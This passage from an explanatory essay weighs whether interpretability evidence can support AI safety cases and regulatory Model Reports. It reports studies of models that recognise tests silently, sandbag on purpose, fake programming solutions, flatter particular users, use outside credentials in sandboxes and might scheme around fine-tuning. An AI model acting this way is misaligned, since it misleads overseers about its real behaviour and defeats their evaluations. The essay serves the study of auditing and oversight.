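| Chat transcripts | Supervised fine-tuning | About the same as with chat alone, near 34% |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 percentage points below chat alone |
| Chat transcripts | KTO | 3.8 percentage points below chat alone |

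White-box tools helped on the models that were easiest to audit but slightly reduced success on those whose behaviour was best hidden. With one tool, which steered the model towards honesty, the overall success rate fell to 22.3%. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

Interpretability tools did help in individual cases. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. On one of these models, the agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, but in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, because features related to regulation and criticism of government helped it work out where to look. However, two of the output-only tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

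Supporters can reply that AuditBench measures discovery, whereas a submission to an assessor starts from a stated claim. For the models that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder displayed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent failed to work out what they meant. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis is much easier than thinking of the right one. A white-box tool that is poor at suggesting hypotheses could plausibly still be good at testing one that the provider has written down, but AuditBench doesn't test this.

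A second reply is that the planted behaviours suit output tools, because a good prompt can bring them out. None of the 14 is a tendency to behave well whenever the model recognises a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025) came closer to that situation with models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Auditors who saw only outputs could not identify them. That supports the claim that output tests can miss this kind of behaviour, although it doesn't follow that white-box tools can detect it. One model behaviour in AuditBench also depends on who is asking, with only positive feedback for Anthropic's researchers and normal treatment for everyone else. No white-box tool helped to find it, but an output-only tool did in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models.

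The tools are also improving. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns activations into readable text. It trains two copies of the model under study, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The better the rebuilt activation matches the original, the more information the words must have carried. On a benchmark that requires an agent to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish, agents with this tool outperformed the baselines. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the tool's developers and does not supersede AuditBench's broader comparison, in which white-box tools did worse.

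### What developers already publish

Developers describe their tests of a new model in a public document called a system card. Anthropic's cards include interpretability results, so they give an idea of what a provider might put in a Model Report.

An early example is Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which devotes more than twenty pages to white-box investigations. The analysts compared the model's internal representations at different stages of training. They also suppressed the model's representations of being evaluated and measured the effects in honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, and in longer audit conversations.

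For Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, Anthropic used a wider set of tools: autoencoder features; attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on the way to an output; and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. When the company again suppressed the representations of being evaluated, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly. In his commentary *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that test awareness wasn't distorting the results much, but suggested this could change.

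In terms of the formula above, the suppression test is an attempt to measure b. A modest increase may mean that b is close to a, so that the model behaves much the same whether or not it recognises a test. It may also mean that the suppression was incomplete and the model still recognised many of the tests. Anthropic can investigate this by trying other directions and strengths. An outside reader can't, because the weights are not public, and has to accept the company's judgement about which explanation is right. (As with any steering result, the increase might also be a side effect.)

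The same card contains an example of what supporters have in mind. Opus 4.6 said less often than its predecessor that it suspected a test, but Anthropic warned that other analyses, some by outsiders, suggested the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. An assessor who had seen only the improved score would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this unspoken recognition with their autoencoder during the pre-release audit. In one scenario, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It declined to blackmail him, gave ethical reasons, and never mentioned a test, but the autoencoder's descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The Decoder reports that the measured rate of test recognition exceeded 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, while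 the stated rate was near zero in most of them.

The analysts concluded that the model sometimes recognizes a test without saying so in its written reasoning, and they corroborated the case studies with other interpretability techniques and varied prompts. The team released its training code and autoencoders for popular open models. Outsiders can therefore study how well the method works on those models, but they cannot confirm any of the figures for Opus 4.6 because they cannot read its activations.

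Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) bases its main safety claim on the model's outputs, which received the best scores to date on an automated behavioural audit with thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. A white-box measurement that Anthropic published two months later bears directly on how much an assessor should infer from the audit scores.

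The card for Mythos 5.2 contains estimates of how often models' awareness of being tested influenced their behavior in an audit. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines these estimates in detail. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means the internal readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of its transcripts, Opus 5.5 on 36%, Mythos 5.1 on 35% and Opus 5 on 32%. If the scores are right, Opus 5.5's awareness of being tested influenced what it did in more than a third of the transcripts from an audit on which it performed well.

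These awareness scores also help interpret the sandbox results. Opus 5.5 used outside files or credentials in 3.3% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 21%, although their awareness scores are almost identical. A general difference in test recognition therefore probably doesn't explain why Opus 5.5 did better. The comparison is rough because the awareness scores come from audit conversations, and an assessor would want scores for the sandbox scenarios themselves. Still, the internal measurement makes one explanation of an output result less likely, which is the kind of contribution supporters expect.

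The awareness scores have a serious gap, however. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour. A model that suspects it is being tested might become more careful, or it might take risks because it thinks nothing is real. The 43% is an estimate related to q, and an assessor cannot correct the audit result without a and b. cheema also finds the card's wording confusing and its disclosure incomplete, so even the prevalence is uncertain. Readers cannot repeat the judge's scoring from the internal readouts.

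Outside evaluators tested Opus 5.5 before its release, but the published results don't close this gap. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested the model's capabilities through an interface over ten business days to find out whether it was accelerating AI research. METR's summary does not assess alignment, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Anthropic's white-box results.

### What supporters concede

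According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that its measurements of evaluation awareness are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. As with a failed probe, a low reading is therefore weak evidence that the model did not recognise the test, but a high reading gives an assessor reason to discount the test's result.

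Sengupta and colleagues concede more. They warn of "explanation theater", persuasive accounts of a model that fail under scrutiny, and expect it to give auditors false confidence if nobody tests the accounts causally. They accept that several explanations may fit the same behaviour, and that activation patching is too laborious for the largest models. Anthropic's work on Opus 4.6 shows that some white-box methods do run on such models, but require considerable expertise and access. Few auditors or certifiers have either, and Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that the necessary tools, training and institutions don't yet exist at scale. They propose starting with pilot audits of medium-sized open models, whereas a Model Report concerns the most capable ones.

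## The case that they cannot yet be relied on

Sceptics and supporters agree that several explanations may fit the same behaviour. Sceptics argue that if an assessor can't tell which one is right, a provider can submit whichever suits it best. They also argue that simpler evidence is often better for answering the assessor's question.

### More than one explanation can pass

Statisticians call a model identifiable if data can single out one set of values for its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether interpretability has a similar property, meaning that only one explanation of a given behaviour meets a fixed set of criteria. They used networks small enough for a computer to search the candidate explanations exhaustively.

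Their main example is a network that computes XOR, an operation on two inputs that are each 0 or 1. The output is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. There are several ways to build XOR out of simpler logical steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1:

(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

Another is to check separately for the two cases in which the output should be 1:

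(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

The two formulas always give the same output, but their intermediate steps differ. A full explanation of the network would include the steps it uses and the neurons that carry them out.

The researchers searched for explanations in two directions. In the first, they tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and kept the 85 that still computed XOR without error. For each of these, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logical steps, and accepted only readings consistent with every neuron's activations. Each circuit had 535.8 acceptable readings on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

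In the second search, the researchers started with a formula and looked for neurons that might implement it. They tested each candidate causally, by changing an intermediate value in the formula, making the corresponding change in the network, and checking that the two still gave the same output. They tried only two formulas. Both got perfect scores, and together they matched the network in 159 different ways. Supporters rely on causal tests to distinguish real explanations from plausible stories, but two incompatible formulas passed this one.

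The problem grew with the size of the network. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations in the circuit search from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four operations. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

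The provider might say that the nine attention heads that reproduce the recruitment tool's penalty for parental leave respond to gaps in employment. But another circuit might reproduce the penalty equally well through an intermediate step that analysts would label "probably a mother". A perfect score for the first explanation would not rule out the second, and an equality body would treat the two very differently.

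An assessor may not need a unique explanation, however. Méloux and colleagues themselves describe a pragmatic view in which an explanation can be good enough if it predicts what the model will do or lets people control it. If removing the nine heads eliminates the penalty on new applications, that remains true however many other circuits exist. This view works well for claims about the effect of an intervention, but it doesn't help a provider that claims its tool makes no use of applicants' sex, because that claim covers every route through the model.

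A regulator could also set stricter criteria. Preferring the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation in these experiments, and it seems arbitrary to reject an account because it involves one more neuron. A more promising criterion would require the provider to justify leaving out the rest of the model. Finally, large language models may not have this problem to the same degree. Méloux and colleagues accept that this is possible but say that someone has to demonstrate it; in a submission, the provider would have to do so.

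### Three studies of one mechanism

The two conflicting studies that Lan and colleagues cite as a warning both examined a small network that combines permutations of five objects. A permutation is a way of reordering the objects, and five objects have 120 permutations. The network receives two permutations and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying both in turn. Researchers can test every possible input because there are only 120 × 120 = 14,400.

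Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network they studied represents each of its two input permutations as a matrix, multiplies the matrices and reads the answer off the product. They had good evidence. Two patterns predicted by their theory explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores. They reported finding the matrices in the weights and the product in the hidden layer. Performance collapsed when they removed the components that mattered according to the theory, but removing the others did no harm.

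In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated the setup and came to a different conclusion. In their account, each neuron sorts permutations into sets called cosets, such as all those that put object 5 in first place, and the network combines many of these memberships to work out the answer. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in a trivial case where the matrix is a single number. They argued that most of the earlier evidence also fitted their account.

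Interventions on 128 networks supported this account, and few providers would submit evidence as thorough. Swapping the weights for the two inputs cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 1%. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution cut it to zero, but reversing both left it at 100%, as the account predicted.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then showed that each team had described real properties of individual neurons, but neither had fully explained how the neurons combine to produce the answer. They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset account cannot be true. The results pointed in the same direction as before, so the original success was weak evidence for the account. Wu and colleagues conclude that in this case interventions could provide strong evidence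 against an explanation but only weak evidence for it. A provider's successful patching experiment may be similarly weak evidence for the provider's interpretation.

In defence of the field, researchers did find the problem, and Wu and colleagues proposed a better test. It is based on the idea that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without trying every input. Their program takes a network and an explanation of it, and calculates a minimum accuracy. This minimum is certain to hold even if the explanation is wrong, but a poor explanation makes it low.

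They ran the program on 100 networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. It guaranteed close to 100% accuracy for about half of the networks and nothing for the other half, so they claim to understand only about half. A similar program based on the coset account guaranteed nothing for any network.

An assessor would like to have this sort of evidence, because the guarantee doesn't depend on trusting the provider's explanation. But the networks had one hidden layer and a task that mathematicians can describe completely, and neither is true of a language model that reads job applications.

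### When the provider chooses the explanation

The researchers in that dispute had no product to get approved, but a provider does. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative situations, in which everyone wants the most informative explanation, from adversarial ones. Their typical adversarial case is a bank that has refused a loan and must explain why to a customer who suspects discrimination. The bank has no incentive to reveal anything the customer could use against it.

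Bordt and colleagues examine methods that explain a single decision after the model makes it. Some divide the credit for the decision among inputs such as income and postcode. Others identify what would have changed it, for example "you would have received the loan if you had earned €10,000 more". Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single correct explanation of either kind. A bank explaining a loan decision can therefore choose the method, its settings and the reference data used for comparison with the customer. It can even choose among several equally accurate models. All these choices affect the explanation, and the bank can defend each of them as reasonable.

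In their experiments, four common methods gave markedly different explanations of the same prediction. On a German credit dataset, they found more than 100 different "you would have received the loan if" statements for each individual. In another test, the explanations for a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those for the same classifier trained on random labels. They advise examiners who can query the system to ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions directly.

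The methods in these experiments work from a model's inputs and outputs, but much of the argument carries over to analyses of internals. A provider chooses which layer to probe, which examples to train the probe on, and which metric and threshold to report. In activation patching, the corrupted input plays the part of the reference data, since a different comparison can give a different result. Suppose the recruitment tool does rely on sex, and any single analysis has a 20% chance of missing it. If the provider runs six independent analyses, the probability that at least one is reassuring is

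1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.74

The provider can then file that one without falsifying anything. Analyses of the same model are unlikely to be fully independent, which would lower the figure by an amount that depends on how often defensible analyses disagree. Researchers can measure how often they do. Providers also control training, and training a model against an internal detector can make the detector uninformative.

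Two parts of the argument apply less well. An intervention yields a prediction about what the model will do, which an examiner with access to the internals can test on inputs she chooses. The AI Office can get that access more easily than a notified body can, so the objection is more serious for the stadium's face-recognition system than for the chatbot.

The advice to test decisions directly also assumes that the system behaves the same way for an examiner as for everyone else. That assumption is reasonable for a simple credit-scoring model, but not for a chatbot that may recognise the examiner's queries as a test.

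Supporters can add that output tests depend on analysts' choices too. A fairness test requires someone to pick a dataset and a definition of fairness. If 40 of 100 male applicants and 20 of 100 female applicants are qualified, a tool that invites exactly the qualified people passes a test of equal opportunity, which compares how often qualified men and qualified women are invited, but fails a test of demographic parity, which compares invitation rates for all men and all women. Tests of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as web search and e-mail, vary even more. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that these tests differ in their tasks, their assumptions about attackers and their reporting, which makes them hard to compare directly.

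This reply works against anyone who rejects internal evidence merely because it involves discretion. Bordt and colleagues take the more careful position that the examiner, rather than the system's creator, should design and run the test. The same principle could apply to interpretability experiments. Sceptics still have a practical advantage, because outsiders can repeat output tests much more easily than interpretability experiments.

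### Whether simpler methods do better

Even an honest finding that others can check may add little if a method that takes less compute gives a better answer. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They wanted to know how well detectors would handle prompts unlike those in the training data, since real users write things that developers don't anticipate. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are about the simplest probes there are and take little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority for the time being.

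In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) came to a similar conclusion. Autoencoders sometimes outperformed simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods brought no consistent improvement. They also looked promising for finding faults in datasets, but simple methods gave similar results. Earlier studies had found autoencoders helpful for tasks such as removing bias from a classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues note that each of those studies examined one example in detail, and that they varied in how rigorously they compared autoencoders with alternatives.

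Later work raised doubts about the features themselves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known true features. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* examined autoencoders trained on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, automated scoring rated the features from these models about as interpretable as those from trained models.

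A high average score for an autoencoder's labels doesn't show that the features reflect anything the model has learned. If the recruitment tool's provider submits such a score, the assessor should ask what score the same procedure gives on an untrained copy of the model. Lan and colleagues recommend this kind of check for interpretability methods in general.

These results count against autoencoders more than against interpretability in general. A linear probe is also an interpretability method, because it reads activations, and it did best in the Google DeepMind comparison. A provider could reasonably file the probe result and drop the autoencoder. But a probe detects only a concept that someone has thought of and collected labelled examples for. Researchers hoped that autoencoders would also reveal concepts nobody had thought to look for, and the AuditBench results offer only limited support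 for that hope.

Kantamneni and colleagues, who are critical of autoencoders, say they can't rule out that the method is useful for other tasks. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they add that a future version might help people understand and control models even if current ones don't. That possibility is a reason to continue the research, but an assessor has to judge the version used in the submission.

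### Reconstructing what an agent did

For AI agents, the simpler alternative may be a good log. Suppose the recruitment tool becomes an agent that reads applications, looks up applicants online, asks a recruiter to approve a shortlist and e-mails the rejections. If a rejected applicant complains, the authority will want to know what the agent read, which searches it ran, who approved the shortlist and what the agent sent. A log can record all of this, so the authority can find out without analysing activations.

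Syed and colleagues expect compliance for such systems to depend more on reconstructing inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes than on presenting the model's written reasoning as an explanation. Written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision. They compare logs only with written reasoning, but a sceptic can extend the argument to studies of activations. An agent's final action may depend on documents it retrieved and choices it made many steps earlier, whereas a typical patching experiment explains a single output. Syed and colleagues consider a full account of the mechanisms behind such long tasks far beyond current capabilities.

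Logs are also easier for officials to read, and an authority can compare some entries with independent records, such as those of an e-mail server. But there is no common standard for recording what agents do, and a log's completeness depends on the provider.

Supporters can answer that a log records what an agent did but often not why. It may show that the agent opened an applicant's photograph before rejecting her, but not whether the photograph affected the decision. An examiner could investigate that by rerunning the task without the photograph, so this example doesn't require interpretability either. It is harder to tell whether an agent recognised a safety test, because a clean log doesn't show this.

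Syed and colleagues see a more limited role for interpretability here. They think it is realistic in the near term to study specific safety-critical mechanisms, such as circuits that lead a model to follow harmful instructions or suppress oversight. A provider could file such a finding alongside the logs without claiming to explain everything the agent does.

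## The case for filing them only as part of a wider safety argument

People who hold the third view accept much of the sceptics' case but would still let providers file interpretability findings as part of a safety case. Each finding would have to support one named step of that case, and the provider would have to state how much the step relies on it. If the finding later proved wrong, an assessor could then trace which conclusions depended on it.

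*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Fields such as healthcare and high-rise building have since adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) was an early proposal to extend them to the most capable AI models, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. A Model Report, which has to justify the systemic risks, is already close to a safety case. The provider of a high-risk system would have to add the argument, since Annex IV doesn't require one.

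### Claims, arguments and evidence

A common notation divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence is an artefact, such as test results, that establishes facts people can trust. An argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim.

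In the chatbot's Model Report, "1% harmful answers on the test prompts" is evidence, and "harmful answers will stay below 5% in real use" is a claim. The provider still owes the reader an argument for treating the test as a guide to real use. It could start by splitting the claim into three:

- **Prompts claim:** users' prompts are no more likely than the test prompts to draw harmful answers.
- **Recognition claim:** when the model doesn't recognise a test, it gives harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the test prompts.
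- **Version claim:** the product runs the same model, with the same settings, as the one tested.

The finding that harmful answers rise to 4% without the "this is a test" direction is evidence about the recognition claim but not the other two, however good the experiment was.

Lee and colleagues studied existing safety cases for AI and sorted the evidence into seven families. One is mechanistic evidence, which comes from inside the model. The others include test results, expert judgement, formal proofs and data from operation. But they also write that the internal mechanisms of large neural networks can't be interpreted in causal or mechanistic terms, so safety arguments that rely on understanding components don't fully apply. Both positions can hold if the findings are narrow. For example, a developer can show that removing a direction changes the rate of a behaviour from 1% to 4% without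 understanding how the whole model works.

### How Assurance 2.0 tests an argument

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases. Its three stages are building the positive case, searching for reasons it might fail, and deciding whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to part of a hypothetical case about cyberattacks.

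In the positive case, every deductive step must be logically valid, so that true premises guarantee a true conclusion. For example, Barrett and colleagues consider the claim that a developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take its model offline. They support it with three sub-claims, which set time limits for detecting the attack, revising the safety case and shutting the model down. But staff could meet all three deadlines and still take nine days if they waited between steps. The argument is valid only with a side-claim that each step starts as soon as the previous one ends, and stating this explicitly lets a reviewer question it.

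The safety argument for the chatbot also needs a side-claim that nothing else about real use makes harmful answers more common. An assessor who reads that claim may remember that users hold conversations lasting hours, whereas the test used only single prompts.

Logic can't settle whether the evidence at the bottom of the argument is good enough. Analysts have to weigh it, and Assurance 2.0 offers several measures. Two of them compare P(C), the probability of the claim before the evidence, with P(C|E), its probability afterwards:

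Keynes(C, E) = log( P(C|E) / P(C) )

Eells(C, E) = P(C|E) − P(C)

If a finding raises an assessor's confidence in a claim from 90% to 92%, the Eells measure is only 0.02. A provider that reported just the 92% would credit the finding with confidence that came from other evidence. Barrett and colleagues note that the method sets no threshold for sufficient weight, so practitioners have to choose one to suit the stakes.

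Reasons why the case might fail are called defeaters, and there are three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a sample of real conversations with 8% harmful answers. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, such as the possibility that the scoring software missed half of the harmful answers. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is good. For example, if the model detected the test, the 1% figure may be accurate and still be no guide to real use.

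The provider has to refute each defeater or change the system or the argument to address it. A minor defeater may remain as a residual doubt, and the decision-maker then judges whether to accept the risk. If a significant defeater remains unresolved, the case has failed. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who decides which defeaters are minor. Barrett and colleagues warn that developers who write safety cases for their own products are prone to motivated reasoning, and recommend bringing in outside "safety-case red-teamers" to find flaws.

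### Where a finding can enter

The most obvious way to use a finding is to support a claim directly. Suppose the chatbot's developer ran 1,000 prompts with the "this is a test" direction removed and counted 40 harmful answers, a rate of 4%. That supports the recognition claim, but less firmly than the gap between 4% and 5% suggests. An assessor who had considered every rate equally plausible beforehand should still see about an 8% chance that the true rate is 5% or more. She would also have to allow for the possibility that the model still recognised some of the tests.

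A finding can also help address a defeater, which is a reason the safety argument might fail. For example, a developer might claim that its chatbot can't help hackers, because it scored badly on hacking tasks, and a reviewer might object that the model may have done badly on purpose. Analysts could remove the directions they associate with test recognition and run the tasks again. If the score rose sharply, that would confirm the objection and refute the claim. An unchanged score would weaken the objection only a little, since the analysts may have removed the wrong directions. Wu and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their small networks.

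Finally, a finding can serve as a check on another test without supporting any safety claim itself. In a safety case, Anthropic's near-identical awareness scores for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 would accompany the sandbox results as a reply to an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to doubt that those results support the safety claim. If a score were high, the provider would file it as a defeater against its own test.

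This use requires the least from interpretability. The assessor needs only a measurement that rises when the model recognises a test and falls when it doesn't, even if nobody has identified the one true circuit for test recognition. Analysts can check the measurement on prompts where they control the cues.

### Combining several analyses of one claim

A provider will often file several analyses in support of the same claim, and their combined weight depends on how they are related. Say that a result favours a claim 5 to 1 if it is five times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. A probability of 80% in one case and 16% in the other would fit. An assessor who starts at even odds and sees one such result moves to odds of 5 to 1, or 5/6 ≈ 83.3%. With three independent results, she multiplies:

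1 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, and 125/126 ≈ 99.2%

If all three analyses repeat the same information, she should stay at 5 to 1, which leaves 16.7% doubt. A package that looks the same would leave 0.8% doubt if the analyses were independent.

Analyses are independent, in the sense used here, if knowing the outcome of one would not help us predict the others once we already knew whether the claim was true. Analyses that can share a mistake are not independent. Agreement alone is no cause for suspicion, because sound analyses of a true claim will tend to agree.

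Barrett and colleagues give a formula from Assurance 2.0 for the value of a second piece of evidence, E₂, after a first one, E₁:

P(C | E₂ ∧ E₁) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C ∧ E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The left side is the factor by which confidence in the claim grows. It is largest when E₂ would be surprising after E₁ alone but not if the claim is also true. With the figures above and independent analyses, the probability of a second favourable result after the first is

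0.833 × 0.80 + 0.167 × 0.16 ≈ 0.693

The factor is then 0.80/0.693 ≈ 1.15, which raises confidence from 83.3% to 96.2%. If the second analysis only repeats the first, both probabilities on the right are 1 and confidence stays at 83.3%.

Most packages will fall somewhere between these extremes, and a small chance of a shared mistake has a surprisingly large effect. Suppose that, when the claim is false, there is a 2% chance that bad labels make all three analyses come out favourable. Keep each analysis worth 5 to 1 on its own, which means that without bad labels each has a one-in-seven chance of a favourable result. The probability of three favourable results when the claim is false is then

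0.02 + 0.98 × (1/7)³ ≈ 0.023

If the claim is true and the analyses are independent, the probability that all three support it is 0.8³ ≈ 0.51. The odds in favor of the claim are about 22 to 1 instead of 125 to 1, so the probability that it is false is 4.3% instead of 0.8%.

Take a developer that studies test recognition with a probe, an autoencoder feature and steering. The analyses might share any of the following:

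- **Labels.** If the same staff marked each prompt as "test" or "ordinary", all three analyses inherit their errors.
- **Prompts.** If every test prompt is in formal English, the analysts may have found a direction for formality three times.
- **Feature dictionary.** Two analyses based on one autoencoder share its gaps and its wrongly named features.
- **Model checkpoint.** A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one moment in training. If it isn't the version on sale, every analysis describes the wrong model.
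- **Analyst.** One person tends to make the same choices each time, and to hope for the same answer.

The analyses may also use one another's results. If the analysts steer with the direction that the probe found, the steering result adds evidence about whether that direction affects behaviour, but it can't reveal that the probe found the wrong concept. A provider should list these overlaps for every analysis it files, and an assessor could reasonably count analyses that share labels or a dictionary as one until the provider shows that they should count for more. A modest check of a different kind, such as a review of real conversations, may then add more evidence than a fourth probe.

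### Adding up the doubts

The chatbot's main claim needs all three of its sub-claims to be true, so here the assessor combines doubts. Suppose the provider puts the doubt at 5% for the prompts claim, 10% for the recognition claim and 2% for the version claim. If the side-claim holds, then

P(all three are true) ≥ 1 − (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.02) = 0.83

The doubt about the main claim is at most 17%, a bound that Assurance 2.0 calls the sum of doubts. It holds whether or not the sub-claims are independent, because it covers the worst case, in which no two are ever false together. If they were independent, the doubt would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 ≈ 16.2%. If they tended to fail together, it could be as low as 10%. Shared causes of failure can only lower the total here, although they seriously weaken the evidence when several analyses support one claim.

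A stated doubt also gives an assessor something to dispute. The recognition claim contributes 10 of the 17 points, and sampling error in the 1,000 prompts accounts for about 8 of those 10. That leaves about 2 points for everything else that could be wrong with steering, which is implausibly small given the results in the previous section. If the assessor raises the doubt about this claim to 25%, the bound rises to 32%, and she knows which experiment to request next.

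A long argument needs very high confidence in each component to support high confidence in the whole. Barrett and colleagues took a seven-component fragment of their cyber case and found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% in each component. Three fully independent analyses that each multiplied the odds by 5 would raise a component from even odds to about 99.2%, just short of that. They conjecture that developers would find such confidence very hard to achieve, especially for claims about the future, though arguments with several separate routes to the same conclusion might do better.

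Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence in safety cases and only one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say that the absolute values their method produces mean little and are useful mainly for comparisons, such as finding where more work would help most. The 17% is therefore best read as a sign that the developer should work on test recognition before anything else.

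Barrett and colleagues also tried to make the input probabilities less subjective. They had 50 simulated experts, all instances of GPT-4o-mini with assigned roles, estimate how likely each of eight defeaters in a cyber safety case was to hold. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%. The eighth, that a model might scheme and get round fine-tuning, received 19%, and it is the one that interpretability would most plausibly address. Ten repetitions gave similar answers, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points, and on 100 forecasting questions the procedure was better calibrated than a human forecasting platform. But 50 copies of one model share training data and blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 separate experts.

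### When results conflict

Suppose two of three independent analyses favour the recognition claim 5 to 1 and the third counts against it 5 to 1. With even prior odds, the combined odds are 5 × 5 × 1/5 = 5 to 1, a probability of 83.3%. If the provider leaves out the contrary analysis, the odds become 25 to 1, or 96.2%.

In a safety case, the provider can record the contrary result as a defeater of the claim, along with its type, what the provider did in response, and who decided that this was enough. If the provider dismisses the result because the probe had too few training examples, it must apply the same standard to probes whose results support the claim. A contrary result isn't a minor doubt just because more results support the claim. This matters because, under Assurance 2.0, analysts leave minor doubts out when weighing the evidence and decide separately whether to accept the risk.

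The first two accounts of the permutation network conflicted because both were overstated. In a case like that, the provider should split the claim into narrower ones and attach each result to the one it tests, instead of multiplying the odds.

### OpenAI's move towards safety cases

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

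The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They say developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. Setting such a threshold requires a way to measure test recognition, and measuring activations could help because models don't always mention that they recognise a test.

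The proposal would also have several senior managers review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The executives in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case, which would count in their performance reviews.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought full implementation would be far better than current practice, but he doubted that it would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also worried about relying on lists of risks. The sum of doubts has the same weakness as those lists, because it includes only the doubts that somebody has written down.

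By November, OpenAI had reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also signed agreements with four outside assessors to complement those cases. One is Goodfire, whose interpretability researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, as Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

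### Tidy arguments and weak evidence

Critics of safety cases worry that a neat diagram can make poor evidence look respectable. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that becomes a bureaucratic exercise to approve a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues discuss a related criticism by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

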